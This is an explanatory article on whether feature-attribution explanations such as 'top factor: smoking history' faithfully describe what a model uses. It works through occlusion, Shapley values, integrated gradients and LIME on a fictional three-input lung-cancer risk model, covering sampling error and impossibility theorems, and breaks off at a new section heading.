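# Faithfulness of Feature-Attribution Explanations: When the Reported Top Factor Is Not What the Model Uses

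## What a feature attribution claims and what makes it faithful

A medical risk model is a formula or program that takes in facts about a patient and estimates the probability of an outcome, such as developing lung cancer within a few years. Each fact, such as age or years of smoking, is an input, also called a feature. Developers now usually fit the formula to the records of past patients rather than write it by hand, and the result can combine so many inputs in so many ways that nobody can tell from the formula why one patient's estimate was high.

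A feature attribution scores each input for its share in a prediction, and the input with the highest score is the top factor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes global from local attributions, using the example of a neural network that predicts outcomes in critical care. A global attribution describes the whole model and gives age one score for all patients, while a local attribution describes one prediction, so age can score high for one patient and close to zero for the next. "Top factor: smoking history" beneath one patient's estimate is a local statement, and it can be true of that patient even if smoking history matters little across the hospital's other patients.

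Local scores also need a point of comparison, because smoking history can only "raise" an estimate relative to some other value. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, that most methods of this kind divide up the difference between the prediction for the case being explained and the prediction for a reference. The reference might be a record with every input at zero, the population average, or a draw from the training data. For a medical model, we can call it a reference patient. Choosing a different reference patient can change the scores even when the model and the patient being explained stay the same.

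### A risk model small enough to check

Nobody can check a real risk model by hand, so the one below is fictional, and no clinical data stand behind its numbers. It has three inputs, each either 0 (absent) or 1 (present): heavy smoking history (S), older age (A) and chronic lung disease (C). The formula is

risk in percent = 2 + 3S + 27·S·A·C

Everyone starts at 2 percent, and a heavy smoking history adds 3 points. The last term adds 27 more, but only for a patient with all three conditions, because the product is zero if any input is zero. Such a term is an interaction, meaning its effect depends on several inputs together and can't be split into a separate effect for each. With three yes-or-no inputs, there are only eight possible patients.

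| Heavy smoking history (S) | Older age (A) | Chronic lung disease (C) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 2% |
| no | yes | no | 2% |
| no | no | yes | 2% |
| no | yes | yes | 2% |
| yes | no | no | 5% |
| yes | yes | no | 5% |
| yes | no | yes | 5% |
| yes | yes | yes | 32% |

The example patient has all three conditions and a risk of 32 percent. The reference patient has none of them and a risk of 2 percent, which leaves a gap of 30 percentage points to explain. Suppose the hospital's software shows the doctor the 32 percent risk and lists smoking history below it as the top factor. What would have to be true for smoking history to be the top factor?

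### Faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language-processing software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. But they admit that researchers have no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is, or of how to compare two of them. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness by the model's behaviour instead of its reasoning, as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents that behaviour for a particular input.

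Behaviour is easier to observe, because anyone who can run the model can change an input value and see what comes out. The eight rows of the table fully describe the behaviour of the three-factor model. So faithfulness here means the degree to which an explanation's statements about the model's behaviour are true.

One programmer could implement the model with the formula and another with a lookup table of eight numbers. The two programs do different things inside, but under this definition an explanation would be equally faithful to both. Jacovi and Goldberg list a similar idea among the assumptions behind existing tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This limitation seems acceptable for a doctor who wants to know what the estimate depends on, but an engineer who has to repair the program might disagree.

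The words "degree to which" also matter, because an explanation only approximates the model and will differ from it on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation. They ask instead for explanations to be graded on how faithful they are for particular models, tasks and regions of the input. In the table, for example, the statement "a heavy smoking history adds 3 points" is off by 27 points for older patients with chronic lung disease and exactly right for all other patients. Just calling the statement "unfaithful" would leave out the useful information about which patients it is wrong for.

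### Convincing explanations, correct predictions and real causes

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. An explanation that lists smoking history as the top factor in a lung-cancer estimate looks right to almost anyone, but a doctor would accept the same explanation if the model ignored smoking. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation.

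They use an imaginary system to show that explanations can help users make better decisions without being faithful. The system marks the words in a text that supposedly mattered to a prediction. When the prediction is correct, it marks random meaningful words, and when the prediction is wrong, it marks random punctuation. Users quickly do better with this system because a silly-looking explanation is a reliable sign of a wrong answer. Every explanation is false by design, though the better decisions may still be worth having.

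Conversely, an unfaithful explanation can falsely reassure users. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, cites experiments on predicting reoffending, college admission and credit. In those experiments the model relied on sensitive inputs such as race or gender, and an unfaithful explanation could hide this and lead users to think the model was harmless.

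Faithfulness is also separate from the accuracy of the prediction. For this reason, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish "explanation accuracy" from "decision accuracy". Suppose that only 10 percent of real patients like the example patient develop lung cancer. The model's estimate of 32 percent is then badly wrong, but an explanation can still correctly describe how the model arrived at it. A faithful explanation may even be most useful when the prediction is wrong, because a developer who wants to correct the error has to find the input that produced it. Shanklin and colleagues describe this as a standard use of explanations, and add that an unfaithful one would direct the developer to the wrong input.

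A feature attribution is a claim about what a model uses, which is easily confused with what causes the outcome in the world. Smoking causes lung cancer, but a risk model trained on hospital records in which clerks had left the smoking field blank for most patients could give smoking history no weight. Medical knowledge that smoking causes cancer therefore does not show that a particular model uses smoking history.

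The inference also fails in the other direction. Changing the entry for chronic lung disease from 1 to 0 in the example patient's record lowers the formula's estimate from 32 to 5 percent, but this does not show whether treating the lung disease would lower the patient's chance of cancer. Haufe and colleagues warn against drawing such conclusions in intensive care, where people have used attributions to look for possible treatment targets. An input can move the prediction because it is a symptom of the disease, so treating it may not affect the disease.

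Haufe and colleagues go further than most, arguing that even a faithful attribution is not enough for the usual purposes, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or discovering new risk factors, because those require information about how the data were generated as well as about the model. This seems right, but attributions still need to be faithful, because a false statement about the model is no better a starting point for medicine than a true one.

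### Three senses of "the model uses smoking history"

People who ask whether an explanation is faithful often ask whether the model "really uses" the top factor. This phrase has at least three senses, and a model can use a factor in one sense but not in another.

In the weakest sense, a model uses an input if it reads it, meaning that the input enters the computation. A model can read an input that makes no difference to its output. The three-factor model reads age for every patient, but for a patient without a heavy smoking history the estimate is 2 percent at any age. Lyu and colleagues similarly distinguish "what is known" from "what is used" inside language models, where information can be present without playing any part in the prediction.

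In a stronger sense, a model uses an input if the output changes when someone changes that input and leaves the others alone. This is the sense that fits a behavioural definition of faithfulness. Whether the model uses an input this way depends on the patient. Age makes a difference of 27 points for a heavy smoker with chronic lung disease, and none for a heavy smoker without it.

Changing an input changes an entry in the record, not the fact that the entry records. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) calls the real-world quantity a "variable" and the matching slot in the model a "feature". A minimal example from Haufe and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. A doctor wants to know a quantity Y, but the instrument shows Y minus an unrelated disturbance D. The best model adds the disturbance back, so output = reading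 + D. With Y = 3 and D = 2, the reading is 1 and the output is 3. Typing 5 into the slot for D while leaving the reading at 1 raises the output to 6. But if the disturbance itself rises to 5, the reading falls to −2 and the output stays at 3. The model responds to the entry for D, and that response makes its output independent of the real D. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such cases call into question the notion of a model "using a feature". A more modest conclusion is that the phrase needs a qualifier to specify whether it refers to the entry or the real quantity.

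In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood-pressure figure, so an attribution can give age a high score even though age has no association with the disease.

The remaining sense concerns information that reaches the model through other inputs. Suppose developers delete smoking history from a model's inputs but keep chronic lung disease. Heavy smokers have chronic lung disease more often than other people, so the lung-disease input carries some information about smoking. The model will therefore tend to produce higher estimates for smokers as a group, even without their smoking history. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) proposes a way to measure this effect. The auditor alters the data as little as possible until the remaining inputs cannot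 be used to predict the input of interest, runs the model on the altered data, and attributes the loss of accuracy to the removed information. Auditors care about this mostly because of attributes such as sex, which a company can remove from a model's inputs without removing their influence. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) addresses this situation and reports that two common importance measures cannot expose the indirect influence.

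### Four readings of "smoking history is the top factor"

Even after we settle on a sense of "use", the line on the doctor's screen does not make a definite claim. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is true of such explanations in general. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so we can assess it only against a definite claim, but a list of scores can be read as several different claims. A reader can take the scores as predictions of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out a few important inputs. Picking out those inputs can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. They trace much of the disagreement among tests of faithfulness to this ambiguity.

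In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They study systems in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers had counted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input. But the selector could choose the answer itself and signal it through the positions of the highlights, for example by highlighting the beginning of the text for one answer and the end for another. To test for such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program to guess the system's decision from the positions alone. On a news-sorting task where random guessing scores 25 percent, it reached 41.4 percent for one of the systems. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictor relied on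 the positions. It does mean that the highlighted words can be the predictor's only input without being the evidence for its decision, which is what a reader takes them to be.

The line about smoking history allows at least four readings:

- *Smoking history ranks first.* Its score is higher than the score for age and the score for chronic lung disease. The margin could be tiny.
- *Smoking history accounts for most of the risk.* More than half of the 30 points between the reference patient and the example patient belong to it. To check this, someone has to decide how to divide the 27 points that arise only when all three conditions are present.
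- *Without smoking history, the risk would be low.* The relevant comparison is with an older patient who has chronic lung disease and no heavy smoking history.
- *Smoking history alone would make the risk high.* Here the comparison is with a younger heavy smoker who has no chronic lung disease.

The last two also need a cut-off for "low" and "high", which the software will not supply unless somebody has chosen one.

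One of these readings can be true of a model while another is false. For example, a lamp might have two switches, both on. If the wiring needs both switches, turning off the left one puts the lamp out, but the left one alone would not light it. If the wiring needs only one, the left switch alone would light the lamp, and turning it off changes nothing. It would be natural to say "The left switch is why the lamp is on" in either case, but the predictions that follow are opposite.

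Which reading of "top factor: smoking" a doctor needs depends on her purpose. If she suspects that a clerk entered the smoking history by mistake, she needs to know what the estimate would be without it. If her next patient is a young heavy smoker with healthy lungs, she needs to know how smoking history alone affects the estimate. The screen shows the same words in both cases.

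## How attribution methods arrive at a top factor

Before the hospital's software can list smoking history as the top factor, it must score every input. Most methods do this by removing inputs and recording how the estimate changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published methods follow this pattern and differ only in a few choices.

One choice is the removal rule, which specifies how to remove an input. A formula needs a number for every input, so a program can't leave one blank. It can substitute a fixed value, such as the reference patient's, or average the output over values from other patients' records. Some methods instead train a separate model without the input.

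Another choice is how to summarize the model's outputs as one score per input. Three inputs allow eight combinations of present and removed inputs, so eight outputs must be reduced to three scores. Covert and colleagues also include the choice of output, which might be a probability or the size of the model's error. By mixing these choices, they built and compared more than 60 further methods.

In the calculations below, removing an input means setting it to 0, the reference patient's value, and the output is the risk in percent. The scores therefore differ mainly because the methods summarize the inputs' effects differently.

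### One input at a time

Occlusion removes one input, measures how far the output falls, and restores the input before removing the next. The name comes from image recognition, where researchers covered one patch of a picture at a time.

score of an input = output with all inputs − output with all inputs except that one

Removing the heavy smoking history lowers the example patient's risk from 32 to 2 percent, so smoking history scores 30. Removing older age lowers it to 5 percent, so age scores 27, and chronic lung disease scores 27 for the same reason. The scores total 84 points, although the two patients' risks differ by only 30. Removing any one of the three conditions also removes the 27-point interaction, so occlusion counts it three times.

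Each score correctly measures the effect of changing one entry in this patient's record. But the scores are not shares of a total, so a pie chart of them would be meaningless.

A program can also start from the reference patient and add each input on its own. Smoking history raises the risk from 2 to 5 percent, so it scores 3. Age and lung disease each leave the risk unchanged, so they score 0. The interaction no longer appears in the scores because no single input triggers it.

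Both calculations need only about one run of the model per input, but each is based on a single situation. Occlusion can therefore miss inputs that stand in for each other. For example, it would score both switches 0 for the lamp that needs only one of them.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the joint winnings of a group of players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. For a risk model, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the 30-point difference between the reference patient and the example patient.

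Imagine changing the reference patient's record into the example patient's record one entry at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in risk when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. Three inputs have six:

| Order of arrival | Smoking history | Age | Lung disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoking, age, lung disease | 3 | 0 | 27 |
| smoking, lung disease, age | 3 | 27 | 0 |
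| age, smoking, lung disease | 3 | 0 | 27 |
| age, lung disease, smoking | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| lung disease, smoking, age | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| lung disease, age, smoking | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **12** | **9** | **9** |

Whichever condition arrives last collects the 27 points, and smoking history collects its own 3 points in every order.

The usual formula gets the same result without listing the orders. Let d be the number of inputs, T any set of inputs that leaves out input i, |T| the number of inputs in T, and v(T) the output when only the inputs in T are present. Then

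Shapley value of i = sum over all T of [ |T|! × (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(T and i) − v(T) ]

where 3!, for example, means 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in T arrive before i. For smoking history, it is 2/6 when nothing comes before, 1/6 when only age does, 1/6 when only lung disease does, and 2/6 when both do. The score is 2/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 3 + 2/6 × 30 = 12.

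Occlusion and one-at-a-time addition fit the same formula with different weights. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) write this whole family of methods as weighted sums of output changes. Occlusion puts all the weight on the change measured with every other input present, and one-at-a-time addition puts it all on the change measured with no other input present.

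SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) popularized Shapley values for explaining models. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Unlike the removal rule used here, theirs replaces the prediction when an input is missing with the model's average prediction given the values of the remaining inputs. This average is hard to compute, so they also offer approximations, such as treating the inputs as independent.

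A reader therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP" which removal rule a program followed. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish four kinds of Shapley value for explaining models and show that the four give different results even on simple examples.

### What the axioms guarantee

Averaging over orders might seem arbitrary. The main argument for it is that Shapley proved it to be the only rule with four properties, known as axioms:

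- *Efficiency.* The scores add up to the whole difference between the two cases. Here 12 + 9 + 9 = 30, whereas occlusion gives 84.
- *Symmetry.* Two inputs that make the same difference in every combination get the same score. Age and lung disease are interchangeable in the formula, so both get 9.
- *Dummy.* An input that never changes the output scores 0. If the record also listed eye colour and the model ignored it, eye colour would score 0, at least under the removal rule used here.
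- *Additivity.* If a model is the sum of two smaller models, each input's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

These properties are enough to work out the scores without listing any orders. The three-factor model is a constant plus two terms, 3S and 27·S·A·C. In 3S, age and lung disease make no difference, so they get 0 and smoking history gets all 3 points. In 27·S·A·C, the three inputs are interchangeable, so each gets 9. The totals are 12 for smoking history and 9 each for age and lung disease. The general proof, which Sarpong and Commey sketch, works the same way. It breaks the table of outputs into all-or-nothing terms like S·A·C, and the axioms allow only one way to divide each term.

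Lundberg and Lee reach the same scores from a different set of properties. The most informative is consistency, which requires that an input's score not fall when the model changes so that the input makes at least as much difference as before in every combination. For example, changing 3S to 6S raises smoking history's score from 12 to 15.

These guarantees concern how to divide the points once someone has chosen the removal rule and the reference patient. They don't show that dividing the points makes sense. The formula gives 27 points to a combination, and the split into three equal parts comes from the symmetry axiom.

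The axioms are also open to dispute. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs instead of over all orders of adding the inputs. Smoking history adds 3, 3, 3 and 30 points across the four combinations of the other two inputs, so it scores 9.75, while age and lung disease score 6.75 each. The Banzhaf value violates efficiency because these scores add up to 23.25, which is not the total change in the prediction.

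In exchange, the Banzhaf value of two merged inputs always equals the sum of their separate Banzhaf values, which is not true of Shapley values. Suppose the developers merge age and lung disease into one input that is either present or absent as a whole. Its Banzhaf value is 13.5, the sum of the two separate Banzhaf values. Its Shapley value is also 13.5, but the two separate Shapley values added up to 18. The other 4.5 points go to smoking history, whose Shapley value rises from 12 to 16.5 because the record's entries are grouped differently.

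Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, but accept that the choice between these two properties may depend on what the summary is used for. For a doctor, I expect both properties to matter less than knowing which calculation produced the number.

### Slopes instead of removals

For many models, software can compute a gradient with little computation. The gradient gives the slope for each input, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. The three-factor formula has slopes because it also accepts values between 0 and 1, although no patient has such values.

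Gradient times input multiplies each input's value by the slope of the output with respect to that input, calculated at the patient's own values. For the example patient, the slope is 3 + 27·A·C = 30 for smoking history and 27 for each of the other two inputs. All three inputs equal 1, so the scores are 30, 27 and 27. These match the occlusion scores because the output is linear in each input when the other two are held fixed.

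Gradient times input can be badly wrong when the model is nonlinear. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with one input, x, and output 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply and then levels off. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient times input gives the model's only input almost no credit there.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, corrects this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the reference case to the explained case:

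score of an input = (its value − its reference value) × its average slope along the line

In the single-input example, the score is the full 0.993. In the three-factor model, all three inputs equal t a fraction t of the way along the line. The slope is 3 + 27t² for smoking history and 27t² for each of the others. The average of t² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, which gives scores of 12 for smoking history and 9 for each of the others.

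These are the Shapley values again, but the match depends on how the programmer wrote the formula. If the programmer writes C³ instead of C, the last term becomes 27·S·A·C³. All eight rows of the table stay the same, because 0 and 1 are their own cubes, and so do the Shapley values. But integrated gradients now gives 8.4 to smoking history, 5.4 to age and 16.2 to lung disease, which becomes the top factor.

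The two formulas differ only for values that no patient can have. If faithfulness concerns the model's behaviour on possible patients, this is a good reason not to use slopes for yes-or-no inputs. A model written as a lookup table would have no slopes to average.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near one case, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). When the simple model is linear, its coefficients are the attribution scores.

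The program generates variants of the patient's record by removing random sets of inputs, and runs the original model on each variant. It gives more weight to variants that resemble the original record. Then it chooses the linear formula with the smallest weighted squared error, often with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.

With only eight possible variants, random sampling is unnecessary. If all eight have equal weight and there is no penalty, the best linear formula is

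fitted risk in percent = −4.75 + 9.75S + 6.75A + 6.75C

The coefficients are the Banzhaf values, as Covert and colleagues show they always are under equal weights. The formula explains only about 51 percent of the variance in the model's eight outputs. It predicts 18.5 percent for the example patient, compared with the model's estimate of 32 percent, and an impossible −4.75 percent for the reference patient. The fit is poor because the formula adds up separate effects, so it cannot reproduce a jump that requires three conditions at once.

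However, equal weighting isn't very local. If each removed input halves a variant's weight, the coefficients become 15, 12 and 12, and the fitted prediction for the example patient rises to 25 percent. As the weight concentrates further on variants close to the patient, the coefficients approach the occlusion scores of 30, 27 and 27. The fit near the patient improves, but the coefficients are less informative about patients further away.

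Covert and colleagues prove that suitable weights also reproduce the other summaries exactly. Lundberg and Lee had already derived the weights for Shapley values. Under these weights, with three inputs, the line must pass exactly through the reference patient and the example patient, and the six cases in between count equally. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's usual weights are chosen by rule of thumb, so its scores may not add up to the prediction or satisfy consistency.

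The penalty also affects which factors appear in the explanation. With equal weights, a penalty strong enough to take 7 points off each coefficient would leave smoking history with 2.75 and the other two factors with 0, so the doctor would see only smoking history.

### The same top factor with different scores

| Method | Smoking history | Age | Lung disease | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 30 | 27 | 27 | 84 |
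| Adding one input at a time | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 12 | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| Integrated gradients | 12 | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| Gradient times input | 30 | 27 | 27 | 84 |
| LIME, equal weights | 9.75 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 23.25 |

Every method ranks smoking history first, because it plays the same role in the interaction as the other two inputs and also adds 3 points on its own. But "top factor" means something different for each score. The occlusion score of 30 means the risk would be low without smoking history. The score of 3 means smoking history alone would raise the risk only to 5 percent. The Shapley value of 12 is 40 percent of the gap, so it doesn't support the claim that smoking history accounts for most of the risk.

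On larger models, even the ranking of factors often changes with the method. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

Some disagreement comes from estimation rather than from the choice of method. Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of inputs, which means eight combinations for three inputs and 1,048,576 for 20. Each combination may require an average over many reference records. Exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, according to Sarpong and Commey, so most programs estimate the scores from a sample.

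The simplest way to estimate the scores is to average the credits over a random sample of orders. The estimates are right on average, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. In the three-factor model, a single random order gives smoking history either 3 or 30 points. The standard deviation is 12.7 points, which is more than the true score of 12.

With ten random orders, age or lung disease comes out ahead of smoking history in 42 percent of runs. With 100 orders this still happens in roughly one run in seven, and with 1,000 almost never. A doctor who reloaded the page could therefore see a different top factor for the same patient and model. All of this noise comes from interactions between inputs, because if every input added a fixed amount, a single order would give the exact scores.

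Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's weighted regression, estimates Shapley values with fewer model runs than sampling random feature orders, for similar accuracy. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to calculate the values exactly in a practical amount of time.

Integrated gradients approximates an average slope with a limited number of steps, typically between 20 and 300, and its basic form involves no random draws. With 20 steps and the slope taken at the end of each, age in the three-factor model scores 9.69 instead of 9. Adding the three scores reveals the error, because they total 32.06 instead of 30.

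LIME can go wrong if its sample misses an important variant. Suppose a program draws 20 variants of the example patient at random, with all eight possible variants equally likely. In about 7 percent of runs, none of the 20 has all three conditions. The sample then contains no examples of the interaction, and a linear fit gives scores of 3, 0 and 0. The linear formula would fit the sample perfectly, so a check on that sample would not reveal the problem. Deng and colleagues list several versions of LIME that differ in how they stabilise the sampling.

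Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws, makes every run give the same answer but doesn't remove the error. Repeating the calculation with different seeds helps estimate the error's size. Sarpong and Commey recommend measuring this error before concluding that two methods disagree. They also recommend checking that both methods explain the same output with the same inputs, removal rule and reference.

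### What a report has to state

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey classifies attribution methods by five choices: what it means for an input to be missing, which reference to use, which path to take from the reference to the explained case, how to generate altered cases, and, for some methods, which rule to use to pass scores backwards through a neural network. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method makes such assumptions, and that a score means little to a reader who does not know them.

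One checklist for reporting attributions has ten items. Three define the question: the model and output being explained, what counts as one input, and the reference. Four describe the method: the removal rule, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms the method satisfies, and the approximation, including sample size and random seeds. The last three cover evidence: whether the scores change when someone randomises the model or its training data, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and known weaknesses in the setting. The entries in an example report on a credit-risk model include 14 inputs, 1,000 reference records and a warning that two of the inputs are correlated.

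The checklist is a proposal, as they acknowledge, and is meant more for researchers than for doctors. Completing it makes an explanation's claim specific enough to test, but does not make the explanation faithful. A doctor reading a one-line explanation on a screen seems to need at least the removal rule, the reference and the output scale.

A factor's share of the prediction also depends on the output scale, which is easy to overlook. Many risk models add up their inputs on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability, and software often explains that sum instead of the probability. On this scale, the example patient's gap of 30 percentage points becomes 3.14 units. The Shapley values are 1.68 for smoking history and 0.73 for each of the others. Smoking history's share therefore rises from 40 to 53 percent, so it now "accounts for most of the risk", although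 the model, the patient and the reference are the same.

A more useful explanation for the example patient might read, "Smoking history accounts for 12 percentage points of the increase in predicted risk over a patient who has none of the three factors, age for 9, and chronic lung disease for 9. These are exact Shapley values, calculated by replacing removed entries with that comparison patient's values." This is much longer than "top factor: smoking history", but anyone with the eight rows of the table could check it.

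## Why one score per input misdescribes a model that combines inputs

That longer explanation, with 12 points for smoking history and 9 each for age and chronic lung disease, is correct for the three-factor model. It would also be correct, word for word, for this one:

risk in percent = 2 + 12S + 9A + 9C

This second invented model is additive, so its output is a sum of separate effects, one for each input. In an additive model, an input gets the same credit whatever order the inputs are added in, so its Shapley value is its coefficient. Any model with yes-or-no inputs has an additive counterpart with the same Shapley values, built the same way by starting from the reference patient's risk and using the Shapley values as coefficients. Here the two models give the same risk only for the reference patient and the example patient.

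| Conditions present | Three-factor model | Additive twin |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | 2% |
| age | 2% | 11% |
| lung disease | 2% | 11% |
| age, lung disease | 2% | 20% |
| smoking | 5% | 14% |
| smoking, age | 5% | 23% |
| smoking, lung disease | 5% | 23% |
| all three | 32% | 32% |

The two models differ by 9 percentage points for patients with one condition and 18 for patients with two. A doctor who suspects that a clerk entered the smoking history by mistake needs the row for age and lung disease, where one model gives 2 percent and the other 20. If her next patient is a young heavy smoker with healthy lungs, the answer is 5 or 14 percent, depending on the model. Both models come with the same explanation, so she can't tell from it which one the hospital runs.

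The explanation contains four numbers, the reference risk and three scores, but the table has eight rows, so infinitely many tables fit the same explanation. Some are stranger than the twin. Suppose the last 27 points go to every patient with *at least one* of the three conditions, not just those with all three. The three inputs are still interchangeable in that part of the formula, so the scores are again 12, 9 and 9. But smoking history alone now produces the full 32 percent, and deleting it from the example patient's record leaves a risk of 29 percent.

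### The four readings, checked

"Top factor: smoking history" had four possible readings, and the table is enough to check each of them.

Smoking history ranks first in the three-factor model, but a doctor who started with the patient's age or lung disease would be examining a factor that matters almost as much.

The claim that smoking history accounts for most of the risk is false under Shapley's division, which gives smoking history 40 percent of the 30-point gap. But no further measurement of the model could confirm that 40 percent is correct, because 27 of the points come from a combination of inputs. Smoking history's share is 10 percent if it is credited with none of those 27 points and 100 percent if it is credited with all of them. In the additive twin, the share is not ambiguous, because smoking history adds 12 points whatever else is in the record.

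The third reading is true, since the three-factor model's estimate falls to 2 percent without smoking history. But removing either age or lung disease instead lowers the estimate to 5 percent, so the high estimate needs all three factors. A reader who sees only one named as the top factor is unlikely to guess this.

Finally, smoking history alone does not make the risk high. It yields 5 percent.

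If the hospital calls any risk above 10 percent high, the additive twin reverses the last two verdicts. Its predicted risk stays high without smoking history (20 percent) and is high with smoking history alone (14 percent). So the same three scores go with opposite answers to the two questions a doctor is most likely to ask.

The scores are exact as averages over six orders. Readers go wrong when they treat an average as a prediction of what a particular change to the record would do, as is natural with a number labelled "smoking history: 12 points". In an additive model, that prediction would always be right.

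### Ten inputs instead of three

Real risk models have more than three inputs, and the problem gets worse as the combination grows. Suppose the 27 points require ten conditions, one of which is smoking history:

risk in percent = 2 + 3S + 27 × (the product of all ten inputs)

There are now 1,024 possible patients. One of them has a risk of 32 percent, 511 have 5 percent and 512 have 2 percent. For the patient with all ten conditions, Shapley's axioms require the 27 points to be divided equally, so each input gets 2.7. Smoking history also gets its own 3 points, which brings its score to 5.7.

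Smoking history now looks far more dominant, with a score more than twice that of any other input instead of a third higher. Yet deleting an entry has the same effect as in the smaller model. Deleting smoking history lowers the estimate to 2 percent, and deleting any one of the others lowers it to 5 percent. A reader who took the scores as separate effects would expect deleting one 2.7-point condition to lower the risk only to 29.3 percent.

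Software often lists only the first few factors. A list of three would account for 11.1 of the 30 points and omit seven conditions that were necessary for the high estimate. An arbitrary tie-break would partly determine which three factors appeared.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a large class of attribution methods cannot avoid this problem, at least for questions about how the output responds when one input changes. The result covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom, with the reference called a baseline. Linearity requires that, in a model that adds together separate one-input functions, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were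 the whole model.

The theorems concern inputs that vary continuously, so let the record now hold years of smoking instead of a yes or no. A doctor wants to know whether the estimate would go up or down if the entry were slightly higher. The theorems need two assumptions:

- The entry has room to move in both directions, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the small range that she is asking about. A baseline of zero years would do for a patient who has smoked for 30.
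- The model could be any member of a fairly rich class. The class must include functions that behave in any way the doctor is considering near this patient and consist of two straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Under these assumptions, nobody who sees only the scores can be sure of doing better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues make this precise by treating the doctor's question as a statistical test. The sensitivity of her rule for interpreting scores is its chance of detecting a falling model, and its specificity is its chance of recognising a rising one, each taken as the worst case over all the models in the class. A coin flip achieves 50 percent on each, while always answering "rising" achieves 0 percent sensitivity and 100 percent specificity. The theorem states that no rule's sensitivity and specificity can add up to more than 100 percent,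 a total that both of these rules reach while ignoring the scores.

The proof constructs two models that differ in exactly what the doctor cares about but receive the same score. In a version with one input, suppose both models estimate 2 percent at zero years of smoking and 32 percent at 30 years. Completeness then requires a score of 30 points, whatever the estimates are at other values. Between 28 and 32 years, the first model's estimate rises from 31 to 33 percent, while the second's falls from 33 to 31. Below 28 years, each follows a straight line from 2 percent at zero. The doctor sees "years of smoking: 30 points" for both. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

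The same construction can also give a score of zero to an input the model uses. Raising the first model's estimate at zero years to 32 percent, without changing its behaviour near 30 years, makes the score 0, although the estimate still responds to every added year near the patient. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded, from Shapley values close to zero, that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A score of zero does not by itself support that conclusion.

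Under the theorem's assumptions, for whatever behaviour the user wants to distinguish, there are two models that differ in that behaviour but have the same scores. This is a stronger result than that some two models must share scores, which is true because any summary of a complicated function loses information. It is still a worst-case result. If a hospital had built its model so that the estimate could never fall as smoking increases, one of the two models would be ruled out, and the second assumption would no longer hold.

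Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied more ordinary cases. For one-input models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve, they prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope in at least a quarter of models, given a suitable baseline. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both tests. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME did better on simple tabular data but no better than chance on images.

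The success of plain gradients is less surprising than it looks, since small changes to one input are exactly what they measure.

### Asking the model directly

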